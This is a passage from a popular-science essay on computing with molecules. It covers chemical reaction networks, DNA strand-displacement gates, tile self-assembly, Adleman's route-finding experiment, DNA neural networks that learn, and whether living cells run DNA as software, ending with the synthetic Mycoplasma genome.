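A related difficulty is that a network has no sure way to respond to the absence of a molecule, because molecules react when they meet. This makes it hard to join two networks. Suppose a chemist wants half of the larger number, rounded down, and adds a reaction that turns pairs of Y into a new output, W. For inputs of 3 and 5, the answer should be 2. But if all 8 molecules of Y pair up before any K reaches them, the tube ends up with 4 W. To prevent this, the second network would have to start only after the first had finished, and no molecule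 signals when that happens.

### Any program, with a small chance of error

Allowing a small chance of error removes the restriction to semilinear functions. In 2008, Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues proved in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks* that a fixed list of reactions in a well-stirred liquid can simulate any Turing machine, with a total chance of error as small as anyone likes.

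The simplest version of the argument uses a register machine, an abstract device that keeps whole numbers in a few registers. It has two kinds of instruction. One adds 1 to a register and goes to a given state. The other subtracts 1 from a register and goes to one state, or goes to a different state if the register is already at zero. A machine with two registers can do anything a Turing machine can, though very slowly.

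To turn this machine into chemistry, let a single molecule represent the current state and let the count of another kind of molecule represent each register. A program that adds register B to register A needs only three reactions:

- S1 + B → S2 (subtract 1 from B)
- S2 → S1 + A (add 1 to A)
- S1 → H (B is empty, so halt)

Suppose the tube starts with one S1, 3 A and 2 B. The first two reactions alternate until there are 5 A and no B, and then the third produces H. But S1 can turn into H before B runs out, and then the machine stops with only 3 or 4 A. Addition is semilinear, so another network could do it without this risk, but a universal machine can't avoid it.

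Slowing the third reaction makes errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If only one B is left and the first reaction is 99 times as likely as the third, the machine has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong. A program that ran this risk 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one error. At any fixed error rate, an error becomes almost certain if the computation runs long enough.

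Soloveichik and his co-authors made the halting reaction, and others like it, depend on a clock molecule. The clock switches at random between several forms, and the reaction can happen only when the clock is in one particular form. An "accuracy species" pushes it away from that form. If the clock has three forms in a row, it is in the necessary form about a hundredth of the time with 10 molecules of the accuracy species, and about a ten-thousandth of the time with 100. A chemist can therefore lower the error rate by adding more of the accuracy species, without inventing new reactions.

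For computations of unlimited length, each successful subtraction also produces one more molecule of the accuracy species, which slows the clock and makes the machine more reliable. If the machine starts with 100 of these molecules, the risks of error at successive subtractions are roughly proportional to 1/100², 1/101², 1/102² and so on. This infinite series adds up to about 0.01. Starting with 1,000 molecules reduces the sum to about 0.001.

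The result also requires unlimited molecules and time, just as a Turing machine requires unlimited tape and time. Storing numbers as counts of molecules is wasteful. Ten binary digits can represent any number up to 1,023, but a register with the same range may need 1,023 molecules, and each further digit roughly doubles this. Eighty digits, enough for ten letters of ordinary computer text, could take as many molecules as there are in 36 grams of water. The liquid must stay dilute, so its volume must grow too, and someone has to keep adding energy and raw materials. A real test tube can therefore run only small cases.

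A better design by the same group treats the Turing machine's tape as the digits of one large number, which avoids most of the register machine's slowness. But their upper limit on the running time can still rise as the twelfth power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps could multiply the limit by 4,096. They acknowledged that physical versions would be hard to make.

They also showed that no design could eliminate the risk of error entirely. In 1969 Richard Karp and Raymond Miller published a theorem which implies that an algorithm can always decide whether a given kind of molecule could ever appear in a given network. If an error-free network could simulate any Turing machine and produce an H exactly when the machine halts, the algorithm could decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. If errors are allowed, H could appear by mistake even when the machine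 never halts, so knowing that H could appear no longer shows that the machine halts.

The theorem applies to networks in which nothing can inhibit a reaction. *Rate-independent continuous inhibitory chemical reaction networks are Turing-universal* (2024) reports that networks of continuous concentrations can be universal regardless of how fast their reactions run, if some species can inhibit reactions.

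### Strands and toeholds

Few ordinary chemicals would react exactly as the lists require of X1, Y and K, but chemists can program DNA by choosing its sequence of bases. A pairs with T, and C pairs with G, so a strand with the sequence ATTCG will bind to one with the sequence TAAGC, with the two running in opposite directions. Long matching stretches bind firmly, while very short ones soon separate.

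Strand displacement uses this difference. A short strand is bound to a longer one, leaving a few bases bare at one end of the long strand. These bare bases are called a toehold. A third strand, which matches the long one along its whole length, attaches at the toehold. Thermal motion loosens the short strand one base at a time, and the third strand can take each freed place. The boundary between them moves back and forth at random until the short strand's last base comes loose and the strand floats away. It rarely reattaches because it no longer has a bare toehold to bind to.

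Toeholds are typically 2 to 8 bases long, and the stretch where one strand displaces another is 20 to 30, according to Soloveichik, Seelig and Winfree (2009) in *DNA as a Universal Substrate for Chemical Kinetics*. Zhang and Seelig (2011) explain in *Dynamic DNA nanotechnology using strand-displacement reactions* that designers can vary the reaction rate about a millionfold by changing the toehold's length and sequence.

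If the released strand has its own toehold, which was covered and inactive while the strand was bound, it can start another displacement elsewhere. Designers can therefore chain many displacements, with each one uncovering the toehold that starts the next.

An AND gate, which should give an output only if both inputs are present, needs three strands. The output strand is bound to an inner strand, and an outer strand is bound to the other end of the inner one. The outer strand has a bare toehold and covers the inner strand's toehold.

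Suppose someone adds both inputs. The first input attaches to the outer strand's toehold and pairs with that strand base by base, pulling it off the gate. The two leave together as an inert double helix, exposing the inner strand's toehold. The second input attaches there and pairs with the inner strand in the same way, which frees the output strand.

If only the first input is present, the process stops halfway and the output stays bound to the inner strand. If only the second is present, nothing happens, because the toehold it needs is still covered. The gate therefore gives the right answer in all four cases, as long as no strand comes loose by accident.

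An OR gate is easier, since two separate gates can release the same output strand. NOT is awkward, because it would have to respond to the absence of a strand. One solution is to use two strands for each signal, one meaning 0 and the other 1. NOT then only requires swapping the labels, and AND and OR gates can carry out the rest of the logic.

In ENGenious (2007), the Caltech computer scientist Erik Winfree compared a circuit of his laboratory's gates to a row of falling dominoes. Unlike dominoes, the gates float freely in the liquid and bump into the right strands by chance, so they are very slow compared with electronics.

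Like a domino, each gate also works only once. Zhang and Seelig point out that every reaction uses up its own strands, so the whole circuit can't simply be recharged. It stops when its supply runs out. A design in *Less haste, less waste* counts in binary while reusing some of its strands, which makes less waste but takes longer.

### From a list of reactions to a tube of DNA

A circuit of gates does one fixed job, and a longer job needs more gates. The universal reaction networks described above repeat the same reactions as often as necessary. To build one from DNA, a chemist needs a way to design strands that carry out any reaction in the network.

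Soloveichik, Seelig and Winfree gave a general recipe for implementing chemical reactions with DNA strands. For A → B, the strand representing A displaces an intermediate strand from a first gate, and the intermediate then displaces the strand representing B from a second gate. Using two gates instead of one lets A and B have completely unrelated sequences. For A → B + C, the second gate carries two output strands. The strength of the first toehold sets the speed of the reaction.

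Reactions between two molecules are harder, because both might also take part in other reactions. For A + B → C, strand B first attaches to a linker gate and uncovers a toehold where A can bind. This step is reversible: if no A arrives, another strand pushes B off, and B is free to react elsewhere. If A arrives, it releases an intermediate in a step that can't easily be reversed, and a final gate turns this intermediate into C.

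The four reactions for finding the larger number can be built this way. The first two need ordinary gates with two outputs each. The third and fourth each need a linker, but the fourth needs no final gate because it has no product.

The gates must be in large excess so that their concentrations hardly change as the reactions use them up. The reactions must also be slow enough for DNA, which means scaling down all their speeds by the same factor. The recipe was still purely theoretical in 2009, but in a computer simulation of a chaotic system with three species and seven reactions, the DNA version followed the original closely.

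The full paper, *DNA as a universal substrate for chemical kinetics* (2010), showed that DNA can closely approximate the behaviour of any system of coupled chemical reactions. Its examples included oscillators and logic circuits with feedback. Together with the 2008 theorem, this means DNA could in principle run any program. In practice, a universal network would use up gates at every step. It would also have to keep exactly one state molecule at all times, so a single stray strand could ruin the computation.

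### A crystal that counts

Molecules can also compute by holding fixed positions, as the symbols on a tape do. Winfree developed this idea from a puzzle that the logician Hao Wang posed in 1961. Wang asked whether unlimited copies of a given finite set of tile shapes can cover an infinite floor without gaps. His student Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of tiles. The proof uses tiles that fit together only in patterns that imitate the steps of a Turing machine.

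A binary counter is a simple example, and *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA* (2000), a paper by Winfree, works through one. Three kinds of tile form the bottom row and the right-hand edge. The bottom row represents zero, and the edge tells each new row to add 1. Four kinds of rule tile fill in the rest. The bottom and right sides of a tile determine where it fits, and its top and left sides affect which tiles can come next:

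| Digit below | Carry from the right? | New digit on top | Carry to the left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 1 | no | 1 | no |
| 0 | yes | 1 | no |
| 1 | yes | 0 | yes |

Above 000, the edge supplies a carry, so the third kind of tile fits in the rightmost place and shows a 1. It passes no carry to the left, so the other places get the first kind, and the row reads 001. In the next row, the rightmost tile has to sit on a 1 and accept a carry, so only the fourth kind fits. It shows a 0 and passes the carry on, so the next tile shows a 1, and the row reads 010. The rows after that are 011 and 100. The rows count correctly even though each tile only has to match its neighbours.

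This works only if a tile must match on two sides to stay in place. If one side were enough, a place above a 0 could accept either the first or the third kind of tile before its right-hand neighbour arrived, and the wrong choice would spoil the count. Winfree solved this by keeping the liquid warm enough to break a single bond but cool enough for two bonds together to hold.

Researchers call this cooperative binding, or "temperature 2". In the "temperature 1" model, where one bond is enough, tiles can't carry out even a Turing machine computation of limited length, as *Sequential non-determinism in tile self-assembly* (2024) recounts.

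Tiles can simulate a Turing machine if each row represents the whole tape at one moment, with one tile in the row also showing the machine's state and the scanner's position. The next row copies every symbol except where the scanner acts. Since the old rows stay in place, the finished crystal records the whole computation, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top.

A DNA tile consists of two short double helices joined side by side, with four loose single strands called sticky ends. These act as the tile's sides, because each one binds only to a matching end on another tile. Winfree's (1998) doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA*, compared what DNA pieces can compute when they join into different shapes. Pieces that only form straight chains can compute no more than a machine with a fixed number of states, such as Turing's wheel. Pieces that form branching structures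 can compute somewhat more, and those that form flat sheets are universal. His simulations suggested that sheets would grow with few errors if the tiles were scarce and the temperature was close to the sheet's melting point.

Each program in this scheme has its own set of tiles, much as each Turing machine has its own table. But Woods (2013) explains in *Intrinsic universality and the computational power of self-assembly* that a single set, given the right starting arrangement, can imitate any other at a larger scale, reproducing both the shape of the crystal and how it grows. Woods also describes a single many-sided tile that can do this on its own if it is free to rotate and flip over. The whole program is then in the arrangement of the first tiles.

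## What have DNA computers done so far?

Bennett's enzymes and Soloveichik's universal reaction networks exist only on paper and in simulations. The DNA computers people have run are much smaller. The first found a route through seven cities in 1994, after a week of laboratory work. One of the most recent learned to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, though not very accurately.

### Seven cities

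In *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems* (1994), Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used DNA to solve a puzzle about one-way roads. The puzzle is to determine whether any route from a given first city to a given last city visits every other city exactly once. Adleman chose a map with seven cities and 14 roads. Anyone can find the route on it by eye, but every method known at the time could take impractically long on some maps that weren't much bigger.

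Adleman's *Computing with DNA* (Scientific American, 1998) uses a smaller example with four cities and flights between them, and lecture slides from Duke University give the DNA code. Atlanta is ACTTGCAG, Boston is TCGGACTG and Chicago is GGCTATGT. A flight's strand is the second half of the city it leaves followed by the first half of the city it reaches, so Atlanta to Boston is GCAGTCGG and Boston to Chicago is ACTGGGCT. When these two strands lie end to end, Boston's full sequence spans the join. A third strand, AGCCTGAC, pairs with that sequence and holds the two flights together while an enzyme called ligase joins them permanently. A flight into Boston can't join a flight out of Chicago this way, because the two halves don't form any city's sequence.

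In the real experiment, each city had a random name of 20 bases. The work then went in five steps:

| Step | What the molecules did | What Adleman did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make routes | Road strands paired with city strands, and ligase joined them into chains | Mixed the strands and the enzyme |
| 2. Keep routes from city 0 to city 6 | An enzyme copied the chains with the right ends | Added short starter strands for those two cities |
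| 3. Keep routes with seven stops | Chains of different lengths separated in a gel | Cut out the band that was 140 bases long |
| 4. Keep routes that include every city | Chains containing a given city stuck to magnetic beads | Kept those chains, and repeated this for cities 1 to 5 |
| 5. Look for survivors | The enzyme copied whatever was left | Ran another gel and read the bands |

The tube held about 30 trillion copies of each road strand, so the right route probably formed many times in the first step, along with a great many wrong ones. After the third step Adleman still found chains that skipped a city, but the beads removed them. The strands left at the end encoded the route 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

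All this took about seven days, including a full day for the beads. The molecules searched through the routes together, but Adleman had to carry out the filtering steps in the right order. In Turing's description of a digital computer, the control unit does that job.

Adleman estimated that the first step had performed about 100 trillion joinings, and that a larger tube could be more than a thousand times faster than the supercomputers of 1994. Those machines did about a trillion operations a second. Today's fastest do more than a million trillion, so they would be faster than the larger tube. Adleman also estimated that one joule could in principle power 20 billion billion joinings.

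The method is hard to scale because the amount of DNA it needs grows exponentially with the number of cities. If each extra city only doubled the amount, a hundred extra cities would multiply it by about 10³⁰. Adleman also doubted whether joining DNA strands, though it took little energy, was useful for much else. He thought that multiplying two 100-digit numbers with the laboratory methods of the time would be daunting.

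### Machines that run without help

In 2001 Yaakov Benenson, Ehud Shapiro and colleagues built a DNA computer that ran without an experimenter intervening during the computation. The machine, described in *Programmable and autonomous computing machine made of biomolecules*, had two states and read strings made up of two symbols, so its table was even smaller than that of Turing's wheel. Its hardware was a restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA near a particular sequence (*Biomolecular computers with multiple restriction enzymes*), and a second enzyme, ligase, which joins pieces of DNA.

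The input was a double-stranded piece of DNA with a few unpaired bases at one end, which represented both the next symbol and the machine's current state. A short "rule" molecule with a matching end attached there, and the restriction enzyme then cut the input a fixed distance further along, inside the following symbol. Rule molecules of different lengths put the cut in slightly different places, so the newly exposed bases represented the new state as well as the new symbol. The experimenters programmed the machine by choosing which rule molecules to add. One program determined whether a string contained an even number of b's.

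A trillion of these machines ran at once in a few drops of liquid and together completed about a billion steps a second, so each machine took about 17 minutes per step. More than 99.8 per cent of steps were correct, but at 99.8 per cent, a run of 100 steps still has an almost one in five chance of containing a mistake. The machines also cut up their input as they went, so they couldn't write data to it for later use.

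Strand displacement made it possible to build logic circuits without enzymes. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree of Caltech used 130 DNA strands to compute the square root of a four-digit binary number, rounded down. Given 1001 (9), the circuit should produce 11 (3), and given 0111 (7), it should produce 10 (2). *DNA nanotechnology* explains that in these gates, which Qian and Winfree called seesaws, a strand that displaces another can later be displaced itself.

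Each of these circuits did one job. *Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (2019), by Damien Woods, David Doty and colleagues, describes a more flexible set of 355 kinds of DNA tile. The researchers changed the program by choosing which kinds to put in the tube. The tiles grew outwards from a starting structure that carried six binary digits of input, and the researchers read the resulting pattern with a microscope. They ran 21 programs, including sorting digits, recognising multiples of 3 and counting to 63. Fewer than one tile in 3,000 was wrong. Of these experiments, this one came closest to changing the software while keeping the same stock of hardware, although the six-digit width was fixed.

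### How much of the Manchester machine exists?

Adleman ended his 1994 paper by imagining a general-purpose computer made from a single large molecule. *A mechanical Turing machine* says that Adleman apparently didn't know of Bennett's earlier work. In 2017 a Manchester group published a more ambitious design for a universal machine that tries many possible steps at once.

A nondeterministic Turing machine may have several possible next steps, where an ordinary one has at most one, and the Manchester design follows all of them by copying the DNA. *Computing exponentially faster* (Currin, Korovin and colleagues, 2017) bases the design on rules for rewriting strings of letters. Suppose a rule allows "ac" and "ca" to replace each other. The string "aca" can then become "caa" if the rule acts on the first two letters, or "aac" if it acts on the last two. A conventional computer would have to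 try these one after the other, but a tube can hold copies of both. Seven rules of this kind, acting on five letters, are enough for a universal machine. The design has 14 chambers, one for each direction of each rule, and a vessel in which the edited strands mix before the next round.

The group tested individual operations. They wrote each letter as three DNA bases and showed that their method could find and mark chosen pairs of letters in a ten-letter string. One pair occurred twice, and the method found both. They also swapped "ce" for "ec" and back, inserted a letter and deleted one. The swap alone took seven stages of copying. They relied on calculations of how strongly the DNA would bind instead of testing the method against every string that might cause a false match.

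Nobody connected the 14 chambers and ran a program through them. Currin and colleagues acknowledge that a working machine needs further experiments, and they knew of no working universal Turing machine made from molecules. The speed claimed in their title therefore describes the design. Even a finished machine would run out of room, because its strands multiply as it works. If their number doubled at every step, they would outnumber the atoms in the Earth after 163 steps.

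### Memories set in advance

An artificial neural network multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It learns by adjusting the weights. In 2011, Qian, Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck built a network of four artificial neurons from 112 strands of DNA, according to the Foresight Institute's *A four artificial neuron network from 112 DNA strands*. The network could recall four patterns of four binary digits each.

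Cherry and Qian (2018), in *Scaling up molecular pattern recognition with DNA-based winner-take-all neural networks*, moved up to patterns of 100 digits with a simpler kind of network. It compares a new pattern with each pattern in its memory and picks the closest. One of their small examples uses letters on a grid of nine squares, read row by row:

| | Pattern | Squares shared with the damaged L |
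|---|---|---|
| Stored L | 100 100 111 | 4 |
| Stored T | 111 010 010 | 2 |
| Damaged L | 100 100 110 | – |

L has the higher score, so the network should report an L.

To do this with DNA, Kevin Cherry and Qian used a different input strand for each square and added it to the tube if the square was filled. Each input strand releases product strands from "weight molecules", in an amount set by how many of those molecules the tube contains. Other gates turn the products into one kind of strand for L and another for T, so the amounts of these two strands are the scores. Another molecule then destroys L and T strands in pairs, one of each at a time. If L scores 4 and T scores 2, all the T strands disappear and some L strands remain. The remaining strands slowly trigger a coloured light, which reaches full brightness even when the scores are close. The pairs must be destroyed before many strands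 can trigger the light, so Cherry and Qian used toeholds two bases longer for this step, which made it about 100 times faster.

Cherry and Qian reduced images of handwritten digits from a standard collection to a grid of 100 squares with 20 filled in. An electronic computer averaged 100 examples of a 6 and 100 of a 7, and kept the 20 most common squares for each. They then measured out the weight molecules to match. For a square with a weight of 0.036 in the average 6, they added its molecule at 3.6 nanomoles per litre, and for a weight of 0.062, they added it at 6.2.

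The DNA network classified all 36 of its test digits correctly, including some that differed from the stored pattern in 30 of the 100 squares. But Cherry and Qian chose the tests from the 90 per cent of 6s and 7s whose two scores were far enough apart for the chemistry to work reliably. A larger network, with 305 kinds of molecule, classified the digits 1 to 9 correctly in all 99 tests. The selection matters much more here, because only 47 per cent of the digits in the collection were recognisable even in principle, and fewer than half of those had a comfortable margin between scores.

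These networks also have no information about which squares are next to each other. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, points out that the 100 squares could just as well be a single row. Moving a digit slightly to one side may therefore ruin the match, even though a person would hardly notice.

### Writing a memory as concentrations

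In 2018 the electronic computer did all the learning, and the DNA only used the resulting weights. *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (Cherry and Qian, 2025) describes a system in which the molecules set the weights themselves. The paper appeared in Nature that September, after seven years of work.

The tube starts with weight molecules for every possible connection between a square and a digit, all switched off. An experimenter adds a training example, made up of strands for its filled squares and a label strand for the digit. According to a plan for the project on Grantome, the basic rule is that a connection switches on only when its square and its label are present together.

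*DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) describes two stages in this process. First, the training strands release "activator" molecules, each specific to one square and one digit, which build up over successive examples. The activators then switch on the matching weight molecules. Each activator can switch on only a limited amount, so the concentration of activators determines the strength of the connection.

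Suppose three people write a 0, and all three fill square 15 but only one fills square 16. After training, the tube should contain about three times as much activator for square 15 as for square 16. In a new digit, a filled square 15 will then add more to the score for 0 than a filled square 16. This difference in concentration is the memory. In effect, the molecules have averaged the examples, which is the calculation that the electronic computer did in 2018.

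After training, the experimenter adds an unlabelled digit, and the network compares scores as before. In Caltech's account, a red light means 0 and a blue light means 1. Cherry and Qian trained the same set of molecules to distinguish different pairs of digits, and Cherry's thesis lists 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. The researchers still supplied the examples and labels, but they didn't have to design new strands or measure out new weights for each pair, which is the main evidence that the molecules learned.

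*A profile in courage*, a commentary on the paper, reports that the network contains about 1,200 different strands and is between 53 and 81 per cent accurate, depending on the digit. Guessing between two digits would be right half the time, so the low end is barely better than chance. The commentary also reports that the memory lasted at least several days, or months if frozen.

A memory stored as concentrations is sensitive to ordinary laboratory problems. Cherry and Qian found that samples were evaporating unevenly in the plates a robot dispensed them from, which made the concentrations badly wrong. They also abandoned their first design after three years because each repair caused a fault somewhere else.

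### Using the same tube twice

Because its gates are single-use, the learning network can classify only once. It also can't learn by backpropagation, the usual method for electronic networks, because that requires repeatedly testing the network and correcting its weights. Huang and Noh describe the network as retrainable but acknowledge that the circuits are "use-once" at present, so retraining must mean preparing another tube.

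Adding fresh strands would supply more energy but leave more waste each time. Song and Qian (2025), in *Heat-rechargeable computation in DNA logic circuits and neural networks*, used heat instead. Their gates contain strands that would release energy by pairing up, but something holds them apart, like a catch on a compressed spring. An input removes the catch, the strands pair and the computation proceeds. Heating the tube pulls the strands apart again. As it cools, strands that readily fold up go back to their spring-loaded arrangement instead of the more stable paired one.

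Caltech's *Heat-rechargeable design powers nanoscale molecular machines* (2025) reports that recharging with heat worked for both a logic circuit and a neural network, and that the only waste was what remained of the input strands. Lara Translate's *DNA circuits store data* gives the record as 16 or more rounds of computation in a system with over 200 different molecules. *Reusable Noncomplementary DNA-Based Neural Network* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another reusable network.

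Combining reuse with learning may be harder, because a pulse of heat that resets the gates could also erase a memory. A network that learns from its mistakes would have to reset its gates without losing what it had learned. Qian suggests that rechargeable systems might make learning over many rounds possible in future.

### DNA against silicon

DNA circuits are extremely slow. Their strands have to meet by chance, and they rarely do because researchers keep them dilute to prevent unwanted reactions. *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a gate built from seven molecules that took about four hours to compute OR at 25°C and about 16 hours to compute AND. A three-gigahertz chip goes through about 43 trillion clock cycles in four hours.

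Zhu and colleagues sped up their gates by repeatedly freezing them in liquid nitrogen and thawing them. Growing ice crystals squeeze the DNA into narrow channels of liquid, where the strands meet more often. Either gate finished in half an hour with five cycles, and some circuits ran up to 120 times faster, although the gates also produced slightly more false signal. Enzymes can help too, and Zhu and colleagues mention a circuit driven by a DNA-copying enzyme that computed a square root in about 25 minutes. Even with these large improvements, DNA is still many orders of magnitude slower than electronic computers.

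A related problem is that DNA circuits are hard to scale up. A chip can contain billions of nearly identical transistors because wires determine which ones affect each other. In a stirred tube, any molecule can meet any other, so each connection needs its own DNA sequence, and more sequences mean more accidental matches. The part of Cherry and Qian's network that picks a winner also needs a separate molecule for every pair of competitors. Nine digits would have needed 36 of these molecules, so Cherry and Qian sorted the digits into groups and needed only six.

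DNA can store data more densely than electronic computers and, in theory, compute with less energy. Adleman estimated that it could store about one bit in a cubic nanometre. But in tests, the learning network was far less accurate than ordinary software, which correctly classifies more than 99 per cent of digits from the same collection.

A more plausible use for DNA computers is processing input that is already molecular. Huang and Noh imagine a circuit that learns the pattern of molecules in a patient's blood and releases a drug in response. *A profile in courage* is more sceptical, because living systems mostly use other kinds of signal, which are hard to connect to short DNA strands. Enzymes that break down DNA could also damage the memory. So far the experiments have used prepared strands in clean tubes, so the medical use has not been demonstrated.

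### Who makes the strands?

The 2018 network was artificial, even though DNA is a biological molecule. According to his thesis, Cherry bought all the strands from a commercial supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, which shipped them freeze-dried. The network's designers had chosen every sequence, mostly using only A, T and C so that strands would be less likely to fold up or stick to the wrong partner. Cherry then heated and cooled the strands to assemble the gates and purified most of the gates in a gel. He also wrote a program that turns a description of a network into a list of strands to order.

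DNA computers are built by people, as chips are. The experiments show that computing need not be electronic, but they leave open whether a computer can exist without a maker.

The enzymes are a partial exception, because nobody designed them. The ligase that joined Adleman's roads and the enzyme that copied his routes both evolved in living cells. "We steal from the cell," he wrote in Scientific American. But he still had to choose the enzymes, write the code for the cities and decide what counted as an answer.

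## Does a living cell run its DNA as software?

Nobody manufactured living cells, which had been copying and reading DNA for billions of years before Adleman used their enzymes to compute. If a cell runs its DNA as a program, a computing system can exist without a maker. John von Neumann laid the groundwork for this idea in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

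### A machine that copies its own description

Von Neumann's lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* discusses a puzzle about reproduction. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants can become more complicated. This is puzzling because a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, plus equipment for following the description, so we might expect machines to build only things simpler than themselves.

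Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of spare part float in large numbers. The machine has three units. Unit A can build any machine if it has an instruction describing that machine. Unit B can copy any instruction. Unit C controls the other two.

Suppose the machine holds an instruction that describes A, B and C. First, C makes A follow the instruction, which produces a new A, B and C. Then C makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases that machine, which can then reproduce in the same way.

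The instruction doesn't describe itself, because it would then have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having A follow the instruction and B copy it without following it.

The instruction can also describe an extra product, such as one of Turing's wheels, which the machine makes each time it reproduces. If a copying error gives the wheel four positions instead of three, the machine's descendants will still reproduce, but they will make four-position wheels. An error in the description of A, B or C is more likely to stop reproduction. Von Neumann compared these errors to non-lethal and lethal mutations, respectively.

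He also designed a self-reproducing machine for a grid of simple units that change according to the states of their neighbours. Blaise Agüera y Arcas reports in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that a computer first ran it successfully in 1994. The machine occupied 6,329 squares, had an instruction tape 145,315 squares long and took 63 billion steps to reproduce.

Living cells also use their DNA in two ways. Before a cell divides, enzymes called DNA polymerases copy it. To make a protein, the cell copies a gene into RNA. A large molecular complex called a ribosome then reads the RNA three bases at a time and adds one amino acid to the protein for each triplet. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* matches ribosomes with following the instruction and polymerases with copying it. The biologist Sydney Brenner, who read the lecture in 1952, told Web of Stories that von Neumann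 had got it right, but that his idea had no impact on biologists at the time.

The match is only approximate, because von Neumann's unit A can build a whole machine, while a ribosome makes only proteins. *DNA droplets for intelligent and dynamical artificial cells* (Takinoue, 2023) instead matches all three units with the cell's networks of chemical reactions. Von Neumann thought a real gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues", not a complete description of what it helps to build.

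### Is everything alive a computer?

Agüera y Arcas, a computer scientist at Google, thinks DNA is literally a program. One of his examples is the rule that if the next triplet is CGA, the ribosome adds the amino acid arginine. He calls each ribosome a tiny computer and estimates that a human body has about 300 quintillion of them, all working at once. Like Bennett's enzymes, ribosomes work through random, reversible movements.

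In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas claims that "everything alive is a computer". He means that the processes that keep life going, especially replication and evolution, are computations, not that living things are digital computers with a central processor.

According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's account of a 2024 lecture, von Neumann essentially proved that anything that replicates must be a computer. That goes further than his 1948 argument, which shows that a machine of a certain design can reproduce but leaves open whether reproduction requires that design. In *Biophysics and systems biology* (2010), the physiologist Denis Noble suggests that before there were any genomes, inheritance may have begun with fatty globules that could divide. If so, the first things to reproduce had no program to copy.

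Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, makes the narrower claim that open-ended evolution requires a machine like von Neumann's. This is more plausible, because a machine that can build whatever its tape describes can keep producing new designs. But a cell only has to build cells much like itself, with occasional changes, not every possible machine.

The ribosome is also a weak example of a computer. It follows a fixed table of 64 triplets, and it doesn't write on the RNA or go back to change an earlier step. In these respects it is closer to Turing's wheel than to a universal machine. The way cells switch genes on and off is more like what we usually call a program.

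### A switch for lactose

The bacterium *E. coli* can live on several sugars, including glucose and lactose. It needs an enzyme called β-galactosidase to use lactose, and *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints* recounts that the bacterium makes this enzyme only when lactose or a related sugar is present. The French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out how the cell controls this. The gene for the enzyme belongs to the *lac* operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on and off together.

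Two proteins control the switch. One is a repressor, which attaches to the DNA and stops the cell from copying the genes into RNA. When lactose is present, the repressor becomes inactive and comes off. The other is an activator called CAP, which attaches to the DNA and promotes copying, but only when glucose is absent. The cell therefore copies the genes only if both conditions hold:

| Glucose | Lactose | Activator on the DNA? | Repressor on the DNA? | *lac* genes |
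|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | yes | yes | off |
| absent | present | yes | no | on |
| present | absent | no | yes | off |
| present | present | no | no | off |

This switch, which no one designed, is an AND gate with a NOT on one input. Its output is on if glucose is absent and lactose is present. When a bacterium that has both sugars uses up the glucose, it moves from the last row of the table to the second and starts making the enzyme.

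Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, warn that the *lac* operon is unusual because its genes are either fully on or fully off. Most genes can be active at any level between low and high, and their activity fluctuates at random. The same protein can also have different effects in different parts of an embryo, depending on which other proteins are present. A small circuit may resemble a few logic gates, but a diagram of gates soon stops being useful when extended to a whole genome.

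In 1961 Jacob and Monod suggested that similar switches might explain how an embryo's cells come to differ despite having the same genes. They wrote that the genome contains blueprints for proteins and also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis". Peluffo (2015), in *The “Genetic Program”*, notes that they devoted only a short, speculative paragraph to this. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr also compared DNA to a computer program in 1961.

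Jacob and Monod may not have had computers in mind. Peluffo discusses the possibility that they meant a programme of events, like the schedule for a conference or a rocket launch. But Jacob later explicitly compared DNA to a computer's magnetic tape and the egg cell to the computer. In a 1979 television interview, he admitted that nobody had any idea what language the program was in.

### Putting new code into cells

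If DNA is software, it should be possible to write some and run it in a cell. Gibson, Glass and colleagues (2010) at the J. Craig Venter Institute made the most famous attempt, described in *Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome*. They started from a computer file of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a small bacterium, and made a few changes, including adding four "watermarks", sequences that distinguished their version from the natural one. The design was 1,077,947 base pairs long.

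No machine could make a DNA molecule of that length in one piece. The team ordered 1,078 short pieces, each about 1,080 base pairs long and overlapping its neighbours by 80. They put these into yeast cells, which joined them where they overlapped. The team first made segments of about 10,000 base pairs, then segments of about 100,000, and finally the whole genome.

The first complete genome didn't work. To find the fault, the team combined synthetic segments with natural ones in hybrid genomes, much as a programmer might replace parts of a program to find a bug. Ten of the 11 large segments worked. The other was missing a single base in a gene the cell needs to copy its chromosome, and this mistake delayed the project for weeks. Larger changes in less important places had no noticeable effect.

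The team then transplanted the corrected genome into cells of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. The recipient cells had to supply everything except the genome, including the membranes and the proteins and ribosomes that read the new DNA. The team had disabled a defence system that would have cut up the foreign DNA. Colonies grew only when both the recipient cells and the new genome were present.

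The new cells grew and divided, and their proteins were those of *M. mycoides*. As they multiplied, they replaced the old proteins with ones made from the new genome. A cell of this kind contains about 300,000 protein molecules, and 20 rounds of division produce about a million cells, so most of those cells can't contain any of the original proteins. Gibson and colleagues concluded that "the DNA software builds its own hardware".

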